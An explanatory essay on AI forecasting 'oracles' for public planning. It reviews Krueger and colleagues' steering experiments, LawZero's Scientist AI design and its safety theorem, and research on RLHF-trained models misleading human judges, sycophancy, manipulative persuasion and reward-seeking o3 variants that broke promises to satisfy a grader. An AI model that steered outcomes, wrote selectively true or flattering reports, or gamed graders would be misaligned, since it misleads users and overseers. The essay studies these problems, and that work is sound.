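In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built simple tests to find out when models change what they are predicting to make it easier to predict. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best forecast for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent, which makes small adjustments to reduce the current error, almost never did this.

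The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often gave up accuracy on one number to make the other predictable. They were still scored only on accuracy, but selection favoured learners that had made their own later predictions easier.

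A second test gave learners a choice between a higher reward now and a higher reward at the next step, while training them to maximise only the immediate reward. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, sometimes learned to favour the next step even without selection among learners. In three of five runs, it kept doing so 80% to 90% of the time. A learner that repeats its choices tends to receive the delayed benefit of its last choice just as it makes the same choice again, so it can wrongly credit that benefit to the current choice.

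Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that predicted which articles people would click. Showing an article increased people's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw used the service less. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also caused larger changes in readers' interests and faster changes in the mix of readers. This extra influence appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%, so developers who test weak models may not foresee it in stronger ones.

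Moving the learners between separate copies of the environment largely solved the problem in the simple tests, because a learner no longer benefited from changes it had made. It didn't work well in the news simulation.

Neither these experiments nor Hudson's simulation used a language model whose forecasts real people acted on, so we can't infer from them how often current systems steer in this way. But the results of Krueger and colleagues suggest that the method of selecting models matters as much as the scoring rule. A company that repeatedly keeps whichever version of its oracle forecasts best in public use is doing something close to population-based training. The pressure to steer would be much stronger for forecasts of next month's house prices, which the company could check twelve times a year, than for forecasts of levee failures.

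## Training a predictor that has no stake in the outcome

An oracle can learn to steer events when its training rewards it for what happens after people read its forecasts. Scientist AI, the most developed proposal for avoiding this, would train a predictor only on a fixed set of past records, so that the effects of its forecasts cannot change its score. The design comes from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* introduced it in February 2025. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, June 2026, revised July 2026) gave a formal argument for its safety.

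They call a predictor honest if its answers depend only on its starting assumptions and evidence, not on the effects those answers would have. An honest predictor can still make wrong estimates.

### From claims to probabilities

The first step is to rewrite the training text. If a builder claims in a brochure that its levees are safe, the system records that the builder made this claim, along with the source and date. Bengio and colleagues call this step contextualization. Their example is the Flat Earth Society's claim, on a page from 2025, that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. The record is true because the society did make the claim. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements enter the data as facts, in a separate format.

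A neural network called the Predictor then learns from these records. Given a statement and some context, it returns the probability that the statement is true. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, which is what a set of starting probabilities becomes after taking all the evidence into account:

P*ₙ*(*y* | *x*) = P₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ).

Here *y* is the statement, *x* is the context, *D*ₙ is the set of *n* records, and P₀ is the set of starting probabilities, which favour causal explanations with short descriptions. When a record contains a claim, the system must consider that somebody may have made the claim because it is true.

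Suppose a levee is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Its builder would call a sound levee safe 95% of the time and an unsound one 90% of the time. After reading the brochure, the chance that the levee is sound is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 51%.

Approval from an independent inspector who passes 90% of sound levees and 20% of unsound ones is much better evidence, and would by itself raise the chance that the levee is sound to 82%. A thousand websites that copy the brochure add almost nothing, since they would have copied it whether or not the levee was sound.

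A model trained to imitate text is more likely to repeat whatever appears often in its training data. When Bengio made this point in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, the host objected that current models mostly reject conspiracy theories. Bengio agreed, but said they still pick up biases that most people share.

Nobody can calculate the exact posterior for questions like these, so a second trained component, the Explainer, proposes a few statements that might matter and the Predictor estimates the probability of each. For the levee, the Explainer might propose that a layer of sand runs underneath. If the chance of sand is 20%, and the levee has a 17% chance of failing with sand and 2% without it, the overall estimate is

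0.2 × 17% + 0.8 × 2% = 5%.

The system can show the council this reasoning along with the number, and the council might then decide to drill for sand before building.

### What the surrounding code does

Ordinary code, called the scaffold, selects the questions for the Predictor and controls how to use the answers, so the Predictor never recommends anything. To compare flood plans, the scaffold could query the Predictor for how likely each plan is to prevent a serious flood and how likely it is to hurt someone, then rank the plans by a rule that people wrote and can inspect. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a similar check on a proposed software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and the code compares those estimates with preset limits before installing the patch.

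The scaffold can also withhold an answer. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. The scaffold then obtains an estimate of the chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. That estimate is 30%, so the scaffold returns a symbol meaning "no prediction" instead.

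This check, called the guardrail, compares the risk of harm after releasing an answer with the risk after withholding it. It measures the difference in log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which gives more weight to changes in the probability of rare events. Raising the chance of a disaster from 1% to 2% adds 0.70, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04. A limit of 0.5 would block an answer that caused the first increase but allow one that caused the second.

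The comparison assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which is often false for a planning oracle. If the river is rising and the council asks which streets to evacuate, people could die if the oracle doesn't answer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that cases where abstaining carries risk need a separate analysis.

### Predicting a consequence without being rewarded for it

A footballer who plays for Brazil could correctly predict the result of a World Cup match by forecasting a loss and then playing badly. LawZero uses this example to distinguish predicting an outcome from steering it. If the player were scored only on how well the forecasts fit matches that had already finished, throwing the next match would not improve the score.

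Consequence-invariant training applies the same idea to the Predictor. The training may not reward, penalise or select a version of the Predictor because of what its answers cause, or what anyone expects or wants them to cause. A company therefore may not release several versions and keep whichever forecasts best in use. This kind of selection produced steering in experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

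In the levee example, the town's oracle scored better by exaggerating the risk from 5% to 10%. Consequence-invariant training can't reward the Predictor for saying 10%, because the score never includes what the town did next. The Predictor can still learn from older records how councils respond to warnings. It can correctly answer 2% when asked "What is the chance of failure if the report says 10%?", since the town would do more upkeep. The scaffold can use such answers to find a number that will still be accurate after publication. If several numbers would be, it chooses among them by written criteria that people can audit. Heitzig would replace this choice with a fixed rule. The town's later experience may enter the records for a future training run as an ordinary observation.

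*The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, says that getting accurate answers to such "what if you said this?" questions remains an open problem.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically, and illustrate it with a number that starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. If the predictor publishes a chance of a move up between 25% and 75%, that becomes the true chance. A predictor could therefore push the number towards 10, while keeping every forecast accurate, by forecasting a 75% chance of a move up whenever the number is below 10 and a 25% chance whenever it is above.

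The paper's definition rules this out by requiring a predictor to treat futures alike if its starting assumptions and past evidence don't distinguish between them. Up and down are mirror images here, so a predictor that gives a 75% chance of moving up from 5 must give a 75% chance of moving down from −5. A predictor that steers towards 10 would forecast a move up from both, breaking the rule. One that steers towards zero would pass, because zero is its own mirror image. How much protection the rule gives elsewhere depends on how many such symmetries exist and whether ordinary language can express them. The paper calls this a critical caveat but doesn't analyse it.

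A partly trained predictor will almost certainly break this symmetry through ordinary mistakes, so the formal requirement applies to the training process. Bengio and colleagues concede that this requirement is hard to check from a system's answers.

### The contrast with training on approval

A human's rating of an answer is a consequence of that answer. Suppose a proposed levee has a 15% chance of failing and the council badly wants to build it. If people rating two reports prefer the one that says 5%, training on their ratings will make such reports more common, regardless of the levee's actual risk. The Predictor treats the council's enthusiasm as a fact about the council, not as a reason to report a lower risk.

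LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that the usual training can create unintended goals by teaching a model to imitate people who have goals and by rewarding answers that users approve of. The result can be flattery or, more seriously, deception. Contextualization addresses the imitation, and consequence-invariant training removes the reward for approval.

LawZero expects the system to resist pressure from users for the same reason. The system would treat a phrase such as "I believe" as something the user wrote, with no special influence on the answer. Researchers could test this with prompts that mention an invented consensus, as He did with language models.

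### The argument that training won't produce a dangerous predictor

Training on past records removes the reward for steering outcomes, but a network could still learn a harmful pattern of answers by accident. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is very unlikely for harms that require many coordinated errors or extremely large errors.

They imagine the Predictor as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To do severe harm to 100 healthy users, it might have to approve about 100 dangerous messages to each, making 10,000 wrong judgements that all point the same way. If 1% of possible predictors made any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share that made them all would be

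0.01¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

The paper offers this only to give a sense of scale, and its theorem doesn't assume independence.

Theorem 5.26 bounds the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor at any given step. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. The theorem groups predictors into bands with similar training scores, which measure how far they are from the posterior. It then states

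P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band of randomly initialised networks. Training can multiply the share in any band by at most *C*. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

The bound holds because, after training, the share of dangerous predictors in each band is at most *C* × *R*, and the overall share is an average across the bands. The hard part is showing that *C* and *R* are small. If training could make dangerous predictors a billion times more common, the bound in the example would be 1, so it would rule out nothing. Bengio and colleagues expect *C* to be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards the dangerous predictors, but they don't prove it.

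The paper also has a simpler result for readers who doubt this. With enough training, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so the system becomes safe if the posterior would be safe behind the guardrail. That condition still has to be checked, since many individually acceptable answers could add up to a large harm. Theorem 5.26 is meant to cover the period before the Predictor is close to the posterior.

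### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem is about hidden goals, but most of the ways a flood plan could go wrong don't involve them. If the Predictor gives a levee a 1% chance of failing when the evidence supports 10%, people may drown because of this error alone, even if the Predictor has no hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues exclude such errors when they come from too little data or computation. They also exclude deliberate misuse, attacks through cleverly written questions, and groups of predictors that interact.

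The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's own estimates, so it can't reveal a hazard that the records don't contain. If nothing in the data bears on why thin flood walls collapse, even a perfect copy of the posterior may recommend building one. The paper doesn't establish whether the data are good enough, and it assumes that nobody has chosen the records or starting probabilities to push events in some direction.

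### Are dangerous predictors really so rare?

The figure of 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ is tiny because the calculation assumes that the 10,000 errors are independent. Neural networks apply what they learn across many cases, so one flaw can produce thousands of errors. A predictor that misunderstood what "vulnerable" means might approve all 10,000 dangerous messages. The share of predictors with that flaw could be closer to 1% than to 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

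Bengio and colleagues recognise that their more detailed bound weakens if harmful errors line up with changes that barely affect the training score. They reply that training would usually penalise a mistake about meaning, because the mistake would conflict with paraphrases, contradictions and other evidence. They also require training to include a minimum share of questions about harm. These measures make a lasting, harmful misunderstanding less likely, but they don't establish how rare one would be.

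Experiments can count against the assumption more easily than support it. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors among networks with similar training scores. Finding many would refute a claim that *R* is small, but finding none would be only weak evidence for it, because the search might have missed them. According to the paper, neither *C* nor *R* can be computed directly in practice.

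### Can anyone separate claims from facts?

The paper specifies what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished method for doing it. Telling a brochure from a measurement is probably the easier part. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a small percentage of errors among the recorded facts would do little damage.

It is harder to train the Predictor to treat "the levee is safe" as a claim about the levee itself. Verified facts come mostly from mathematics, computer programs and scientific measurements, while evidence about councils, builders and voters consists largely of what people have said. In those areas, the Predictor might learn to treat the sentence as meaning "experts would call the levee safe". The two meanings agree in most records but differ in the cases where a council most needs an independent estimate.

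Bengio and colleagues argue that facts explain the records better than a theory about what experts say. A weak levee would explain an inspector's worry, damp cellars and an eventual flood, whereas the theory about experts would need a separate explanation for each. They present this as an assumption to test, for example by asking the same question in the factual format and in the "someone claimed" format and comparing the answers. A network could also hold beliefs that it never expresses in words, and they say their design only partly solves this problem.

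When the host asked whether the factual format might stop working outside science, Bengio answered that the system would fail by becoming unsure, giving probabilities far from 0 and 1. This is much safer than false confidence, but an oracle that gives every flood plan a 50% chance of success doesn't help anyone choose between them.

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that no amount of passive data can identify the right causal model without causal assumptions or action. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. These assumptions may not be enough. In the records of towns with levees, the levees came before the floods but didn't cause them. However, the Predictor doesn't have to learn from passive data alone. Bengio says it can train on records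 of what other people and AI agents did and what followed, which would include experiments. If the records can't separate two explanations, its posterior should give weight to both.

### Can it compete with systems that act?

According to the same critique, a system that doesn't explore will always trail those that do. Bengio answers that the Predictor can estimate which experiment would teach people the most, and a separate, supervised system can then run it. He also expects no large increase in training costs, because the design can use the same networks and raw text as current models. He thinks its structured reasoning might make it more capable.

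The host doubted this, arguing that companies would already be investing heavily in a method that produced better models. Bengio replied that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to what they already do, and that the mathematics was still unpublished when they spoke in April 2026. According to Wiblin, LawZero had by then raised about $35 million from philanthropists, and a full-scale model would cost billions. Critics worry that the method will arrive too late to matter.

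A town would compare such a system with the general models it can already consult, but no one can tell which forecasts better until someone trains a Predictor.

### Who thinks of the plans?

The Predictor can assess the claim that "paying farmers upstream to let their fields flood will avoid 30 million of damage", but it relies on a generator to suggest the idea. Fornasiere and colleagues don't require the generator to be neutral. They compare this to checking a mathematical proof, which can be done without trusting whoever wrote it.

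A flood plan is harder to check than a proof, because the Predictor's estimates contain errors and a search can find them. Suppose it wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. If a generator submits 1,000 harmful plans with independent errors, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9999¹'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10%.

With 50,000 plans it is over 99%. A generator that learned from past rejections could succeed much sooner.

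Bengio accepts that no guardrail can withstand a fully adversarial search. He proposes training the part that suggests actions together with the part that checks them, and keeping the suggesting part away from plans where the checker's estimate is unreliable. This would work only if the system can identify those plans. A predictor trained without any examples of collapsing walls might make a wrong prediction about one with high confidence.

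The people who define harm face a similar problem. The LessWrong critique gives the example of asking how to cure cancer and getting a plan that includes building an AI agent to do it. A guardrail would block this plan only if its definition of harm covered the danger. Bengio and colleagues say their argument can tolerate an imperfect definition, since the definition affects only the guardrail and their analysis of the system. But a generator that searches for plans the guardrail will approve may find harmful ones that the definition misses.

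The Predictor could still help the council decide whether to keep searching. The council could ask how likely it is that some plan costing less than 12 million would avoid more than 30 million of damage. If the probability is high, the council should keep looking.

### What LawZero has built

LawZero's publications up to September 2026 don't report a complete Scientist AI. The July paper proposes experiments but contains no results from a trained Predictor, and in September Lu and Bengio still referred to the system's "design requirements". Fornasiere and colleagues say work on the components is under way, with tests at increasing scales.

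In the April interview, Bengio described two kinds of experiment. One would train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion weights, from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size and training data. The other would continue training an existing language model with the new objective and rewritten text. The second approach is much cheaper and should produce a more capable system, but the mathematical guarantee would not apply because it requires starting from a random network.

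LawZero hopes to show that deception falls as this extra training continues, while ability stays the same. Ability was hard to measure in its early experiments because most of the open-weight models it tried did worse on standard benchmarks after even a little further training of any kind. Bengio attributes this drop to developers having fitted the models too closely to those benchmarks.

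## How a report comes to persuade instead of inform

Scientist AI is still a design. Developers train today's models partly by rewarding answers that human raters or automated graders approve of. Such a model may find good plans and estimate their consequences well, but still write a report that leaves the user with false beliefs. Training could reward a report for giving the user accurate beliefs, for leading to a good result, or for winning the user's approval.

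### Three ways to score a report

Suppose the council has 15 million to spend, which rules out the buyouts, and refuses any plan with more than a 3% chance of failing. The levee's chance of failing is 5% and the pumps' is 10%. The mayor has campaigned for the pumps. The table compares three reports the oracle could write, with the council's approval on an invented scale from 0 to 10:

| Report | Error in the stated risk | Net benefit (millions) | Approval |
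|---|---|---|---|
| The levee is best and has a 5% chance of failing | 0 points | 0 | 4 |
| The levee is best and has a 1% chance of failing | 4 points | 18 | 6 |
| The pumps are best and have a 2% chance of failing | 8 points | 9 | 9 |

An oracle rewarded for accurate beliefs does best by reporting honestly, even though the council then builds nothing. If it is rewarded for good results, it does best by understating the levee's risk, because the council then builds the most valuable plan it can afford. If it is rewarded for approval, it does best by telling the mayor that the pumps were the right choice all along.

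Rewarding an oracle for good results permits useful falsehoods, as Yudkowsky pointed out in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. In the example, the town gains 18 million, but the false figure takes away the council's decision about how much risk to accept. The council may have set its 3% limit because it fears a sudden failure more than a slow loss of money. Once it finds out, it will also have no reason to believe the next report.

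Rewarding accurate beliefs is less safe than it seems, because it would also reward a report that predicts a patient's death and makes the prediction true by driving the patient to despair, as in Yudkowsky's example. Someone also has to choose which beliefs to score. If they score only beliefs about cost and the chance of failure, an oracle gains nothing by mentioning that a levee would flood the village across the river. A proper scoring rule doesn't solve this problem, because it checks the figures in the report and not what the council believes after reading them.

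As for approval, Yudkowsky pointed out that a system scored on the user's happiness would be pushed to convince the user to take drugs. He also expected designers to ask for understandable plans once they tired of taking answers on faith. That request can become another way of scoring plans by approval. If graders check only whether an explanation feels clear, a simple wrong explanation will score higher than a complicated right one.

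### Two true reports on the same levee

An oracle can mislead a council without stating anything false. Here is a report on the riverbank levee, using the estimates from earlier sections:

> The levee would roughly halve the town's chance of a serious flood over the next thirty years. On average it avoids 2.50 of damage for every 1.00 it costs, and it has a 95% chance of holding. It costs 8 million less than buying out the exposed houses.

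Here is another, based on the same estimates:

> Even with the levee, the town has about a 30% chance of a serious flood over the next thirty years. The town has a 70% chance of ending up 12 million worse off than if it had built nothing. The levee is five times as likely to fail as the buyouts and costs twice as much as the pumps. It would also cause 5 million in damage in the village across the river.

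Every sentence in both reports is factually accurate. The flood risk falls from about 60% to about 30%, which the favourable report describes as a halving and the unfavourable one as a remaining danger. A 95% chance that the levee holds is the same as a 5% chance that it fails, but the 5% sounds worse next to the buyouts' 1%. The favourable report compares the levee's cost with that of the more expensive buyouts, while the unfavourable one compares it with that of the cheaper pumps. The favourable report also omits the village, and the unfavourable one omits the average return. Each opens with its strongest point, so a councillor who reads only the first line will get the intended impression.

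A writer has a lot of freedom in choosing which facts to include. If the oracle has 40 true sentences about the levee and room for four, it can choose among 91,390 sets, even before considering their order. A training process that favours the set people like best can make the oracle's reports much more persuasive while every sentence stays true.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which gives people relevant facts and sound reasons and lets them think, from manipulation, which bypasses their ability to reason. The favourable flood report contains only relevant facts, but it leaves out the village. If the councillors would change their minds on hearing about the village, the report has worked by keeping them from reasoning about it. A list of forbidden tactics would probably miss this kind of omission.

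### Training on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest early evidence that ordinary training can make a model persuasive without making it accurate. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, usually with a cheaper automatic score in place of human ratings.

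Wen and colleagues used two training tasks. In the first, the model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. They trained it with two different rewards, one learned from human judgements of such arguments and the other from general preferences between chatbot answers. In the second task, the model wrote programs and was rewarded when a program passed its two simplest tests. They chose this reward because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

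People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes each and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
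|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers became hardly any more correct. The judges didn't put in less effort either, since the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and tried slightly more tests.

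The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their fallacies were harder to spot. Some arguments quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, so even a reader who checked the quotation could be misled. The model's wrong programs were harder to read and had fewer of the obvious errors that the students looked for first. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program, but it passed every test the human judge wrote.

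A council reading a long report before a vote is in much the same position as someone with three minutes to read a long passage. Both have the evidence but not the time to go through all of it. However, the experiment's models were small even for 2024, and each answer was either right or wrong. The experiment shows that this kind of training can teach a model to mislead, but it doesn't measure how much current models mislead people about plans.

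### Facts persuade, including wrong ones

An honest oracle can avoid vivid stories and flattery and still persuade people with factual claims, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found more persuasive in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, and compared people's opinions afterwards with those of a control group. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Appeals to the person's moral values did worse than the simple instruction, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

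Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but the methods that produced more claims also tended to produce more wrong ones. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue using information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

Selecting replies for persuasiveness had a similar effect. In one experiment, open-weight models wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and another model picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This made the conversations 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. An oracle that drafts a dozen reports and submits the one it predicts its users will like best would be using the same procedure.

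The researchers also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average system in the study made 5.6, of which 16% were inaccurate. The combined system would therefore make between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one for the average system.

However, the falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims added no persuasive power once the total number of claims was taken into account. The inaccuracies plausibly arise because a model pushed to supply more evidence runs out of facts it can state accurately. An oracle may therefore lose little persuasive power by sticking to the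 truth, but readers have reason to be suspicious of a long report full of figures, even if its length makes it look well supported.

The same persuasive power can also correct mistakes. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that conversations with an AI system durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites their work as evidence of how persuasive AI can be. A council convinced that its old levee is indestructible might need a similar conversation. An oracle's persuasion should be judged by whether its evidence supports the belief it moves people towards.

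### Taking the user's side

Users usually come to a planning oracle with a preference, and a model can win their approval by supporting it. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often, on average, than human advisers did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 online forum posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model. Half received answers supporting what they had done, and the others received disapproving answers. Those who received supportive answers rated themselves about 25% more in the right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, than the others did. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

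The supportive answers were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, the same kind of omission as leaving out the village across the river. Participants still often described the supportive models as "objective" or "fair", and people who saw an adviser as more objective were more strongly affected by its support.

In an experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), consulting a model moved people away from what they already wanted, contrary to what these results might suggest. Of the 249 researchers asked to predict the outcome, 82% expected the model to push people further towards what they wanted.

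About 1,500 Americans each faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as dividing money between savings and shares or choosing how much a business should produce. They first said which way they were leaning, then made some of the decisions after a short chat with a model and others without one. The model was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning, and 62% of the arguments it raised were on the participant's side.

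Yet the chat brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. It also made their decisions more accurate on questions with a correct answer. The slanted advice still contained facts and objections that people had not considered. Choices moved closer together when the model gave a larger share of opposing arguments and more objective facts.

Readers can also correct for a slant they expect. If every report halves the true chance of failure, a council that knows this can double the figure. But suppose the oracle halves the stated risk only for plans the council already likes. Doubling every figure would then overstate the risk of the other plans. In line with this, when Conlon and Schwardmann told the model to help participants feel confident in their leaning, the gap between supporting and opposing arguments grew from 29 points to 59, and the benefit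 shrank. Even then, the chat didn't push people further apart than having no chat.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Cheng and colleagues compared a supportive model with a disapproving one, leaving out a neutral version because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. Their results therefore can't show whether people would have been better off with no advice. Their participants were also judging their own conduct in a personal quarrel, and people probably find it harder to discount agreement there than when dividing money between savings and shares. For a planning oracle, the most worrying users may be those who have already committed to a plan, such as a mayor who campaigned for the pumps.

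The studies also disagree about whether users want more flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred the supportive model to the disapproving one. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. When the researchers sent standard messages to 102 other models, they found that the ordinary version was about as sycophantic as the average and saw no sign that newer models were worse. Companies may already have settled near the amount of agreement that users like best, though a different amount might serve them better.

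### From opinions to choices between plans

The sizes of the effects found in political persuasion experiments probably don't carry over to recommended plans. A person can change a political opinion without spending anything, and a survey can record the change minutes later, but a council that adopts a plan has to pay for it. Most persuasion experiments also instruct the model to argue for a position, which someone asking for a plan doesn't need to do. The link between selecting for persuasion and losing accuracy may well carry over, though, because it arises from how people respond to claims they can't check.

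Akbulut and colleagues tested choices closer to plans in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Besides considering political questions, participants divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. Some talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to favour one option, while others read cards that were also one-sided. Afterwards, participants could stake or give up part of a small bonus to act on their choice.

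The researchers gave the model its hidden goal through one of two prompts. The first told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and the second told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. On the investment task, both versions changed more minds than the cards did and led more people to stake their bonus, and the two versions did not differ significantly on either measure. On the political questions, the manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies under the first prompt and 8.8% under the second, but the two versions were about equally effective. Counting suspicious phrases would have been a poor guide to how persuasive each version was.

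For supplements, however, only the version with manipulative instructions changed more minds than the cards did. The other version was worse than the cards at strengthening views people already held. Effects also varied between countries, with India usually differing from the other two. An oracle tested on investment advice in Britain may therefore not have the same effect when it gives medical advice in India.

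Advice doesn't always change what people do with money. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody, and neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. This result may not apply to a council that has never bought a flood defence. People may already have firm views about giving to charity, and the council has much less to go on.

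Advice also varies between systems even when no one is trying to persuade the user. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) compared two OpenAI models given identical information about eleven Korean pension products. GPT-4 Turbo favoured products with high past returns and high risk, while GPT-4o favoured safer ones. Either portfolio could be plausibly justified using only true statements, so a convincing rationale is weak evidence that a plan suits the user better than the alternatives.

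A town cannot count on its own experts to win the argument when they disagree with the oracle. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) gives evidence for this concern. An engineer who is right about the levee may still lose a written debate to a system that can produce twenty figures in a few seconds.

### Does the model mean to mislead?

Training can produce misleading reports even if the model doesn't represent any aim to mislead. Suppose a model writes a frank report 90% of the time and a reassuring one 10% of the time, and raters approve of 60% of the frank reports and 80% of the reassuring ones. If each round of training reweights the two kinds in proportion to their approval rates, the odds of a reassuring report start at 1 to 9 and grow by a factor of 80/60 each round. After eight rounds, the model writes a reassuring report about 53% of the time, and after sixteen,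 about 92%.

The results of Wen and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. The researchers did not instruct the model to deceive or give it examples of deception. Models trained on the correct answers instead of approval misled people far less often.

A model may represent its grader and adjust its behaviour to what it believes the grader will reward, rather than only repeat what raters liked. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like an honest one as long as the grader rewards honesty.

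To separate the two, the researchers changed what the model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described both preferences because a model told only about the grader's might reasonably infer that its developers wanted the same thing.

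Both copies started from a late version of OpenAI's o3, taken from a training run without safety training. Each then faced a task it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The copy that had learned that the grader rewards finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, and the other copy 9%. When the copies started from an earlier version from the same run, the figures were 40% and 24%. On a range of coding tasks, later versions also tended to side with the grader more than earlier ones did.

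This is closer to intent, and the model often stated the choice in its written reasoning. But it was pursuing the grader's approval, not trying to make a user believe something false. The tests used intermediate versions without safety training, on tasks involving code and promises instead of forecasts. The evidence for selection towards approval is fairly direct, and there is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model pursue its grader's approval. But none of these experiments shows a released model that tries, without instructions, to mislead people about the consequences of a plan.

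One detection method, which reads a model's internal activity, had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. When Wen and colleagues tried it on their own models, which had learned to mislead as a side effect of training, it did little better than guessing. A lie detector may therefore miss an oracle's misleading reports if the oracle learned to write them because they received the best ratings.

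Suppose an oracle seeks reward from graders who can check its estimates of construction costs, but can only judge whether its account of the long-term risks sounds reasonable. The oracle could estimate the costs accurately and describe the risks in whatever way the graders would find persuasive. Its good record on costs would make the rest of the report more believable.

### What helps

The most direct remedy is to reward correct answers instead of approval. The models that Wen and colleagues trained this way misled people less and became more accurate. But this requires knowing the correct answer, which is possible for a program with a full set of tests but rarely for a plan for a levee. The training that Bengio and colleagues propose for Scientist AI would also remove the reward for approval.

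Different methods of learning from successful conversations can have different side effects. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained open-weight models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points, with no significant change in persuasiveness. Selecting the most persuasive of a dozen replies had lowered accuracy in the same models.

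Training against misleading answers is less reliable if the model is a reward-seeker. Højmark and colleagues point out that such training may teach the model only what graders look for in that setting. Testing the model on more varied tasks may not expose the problem, because a model that correctly predicts each grader's preferences will pass.

Some simple changes to the report seem to do little to reduce its influence. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from an AI system and others that a person had written it. People trusted the adviser less when they thought it was an AI, but its support influenced their judgement just as much. Replacing a warm tone with a neutral one made no significant difference to their judgement either.

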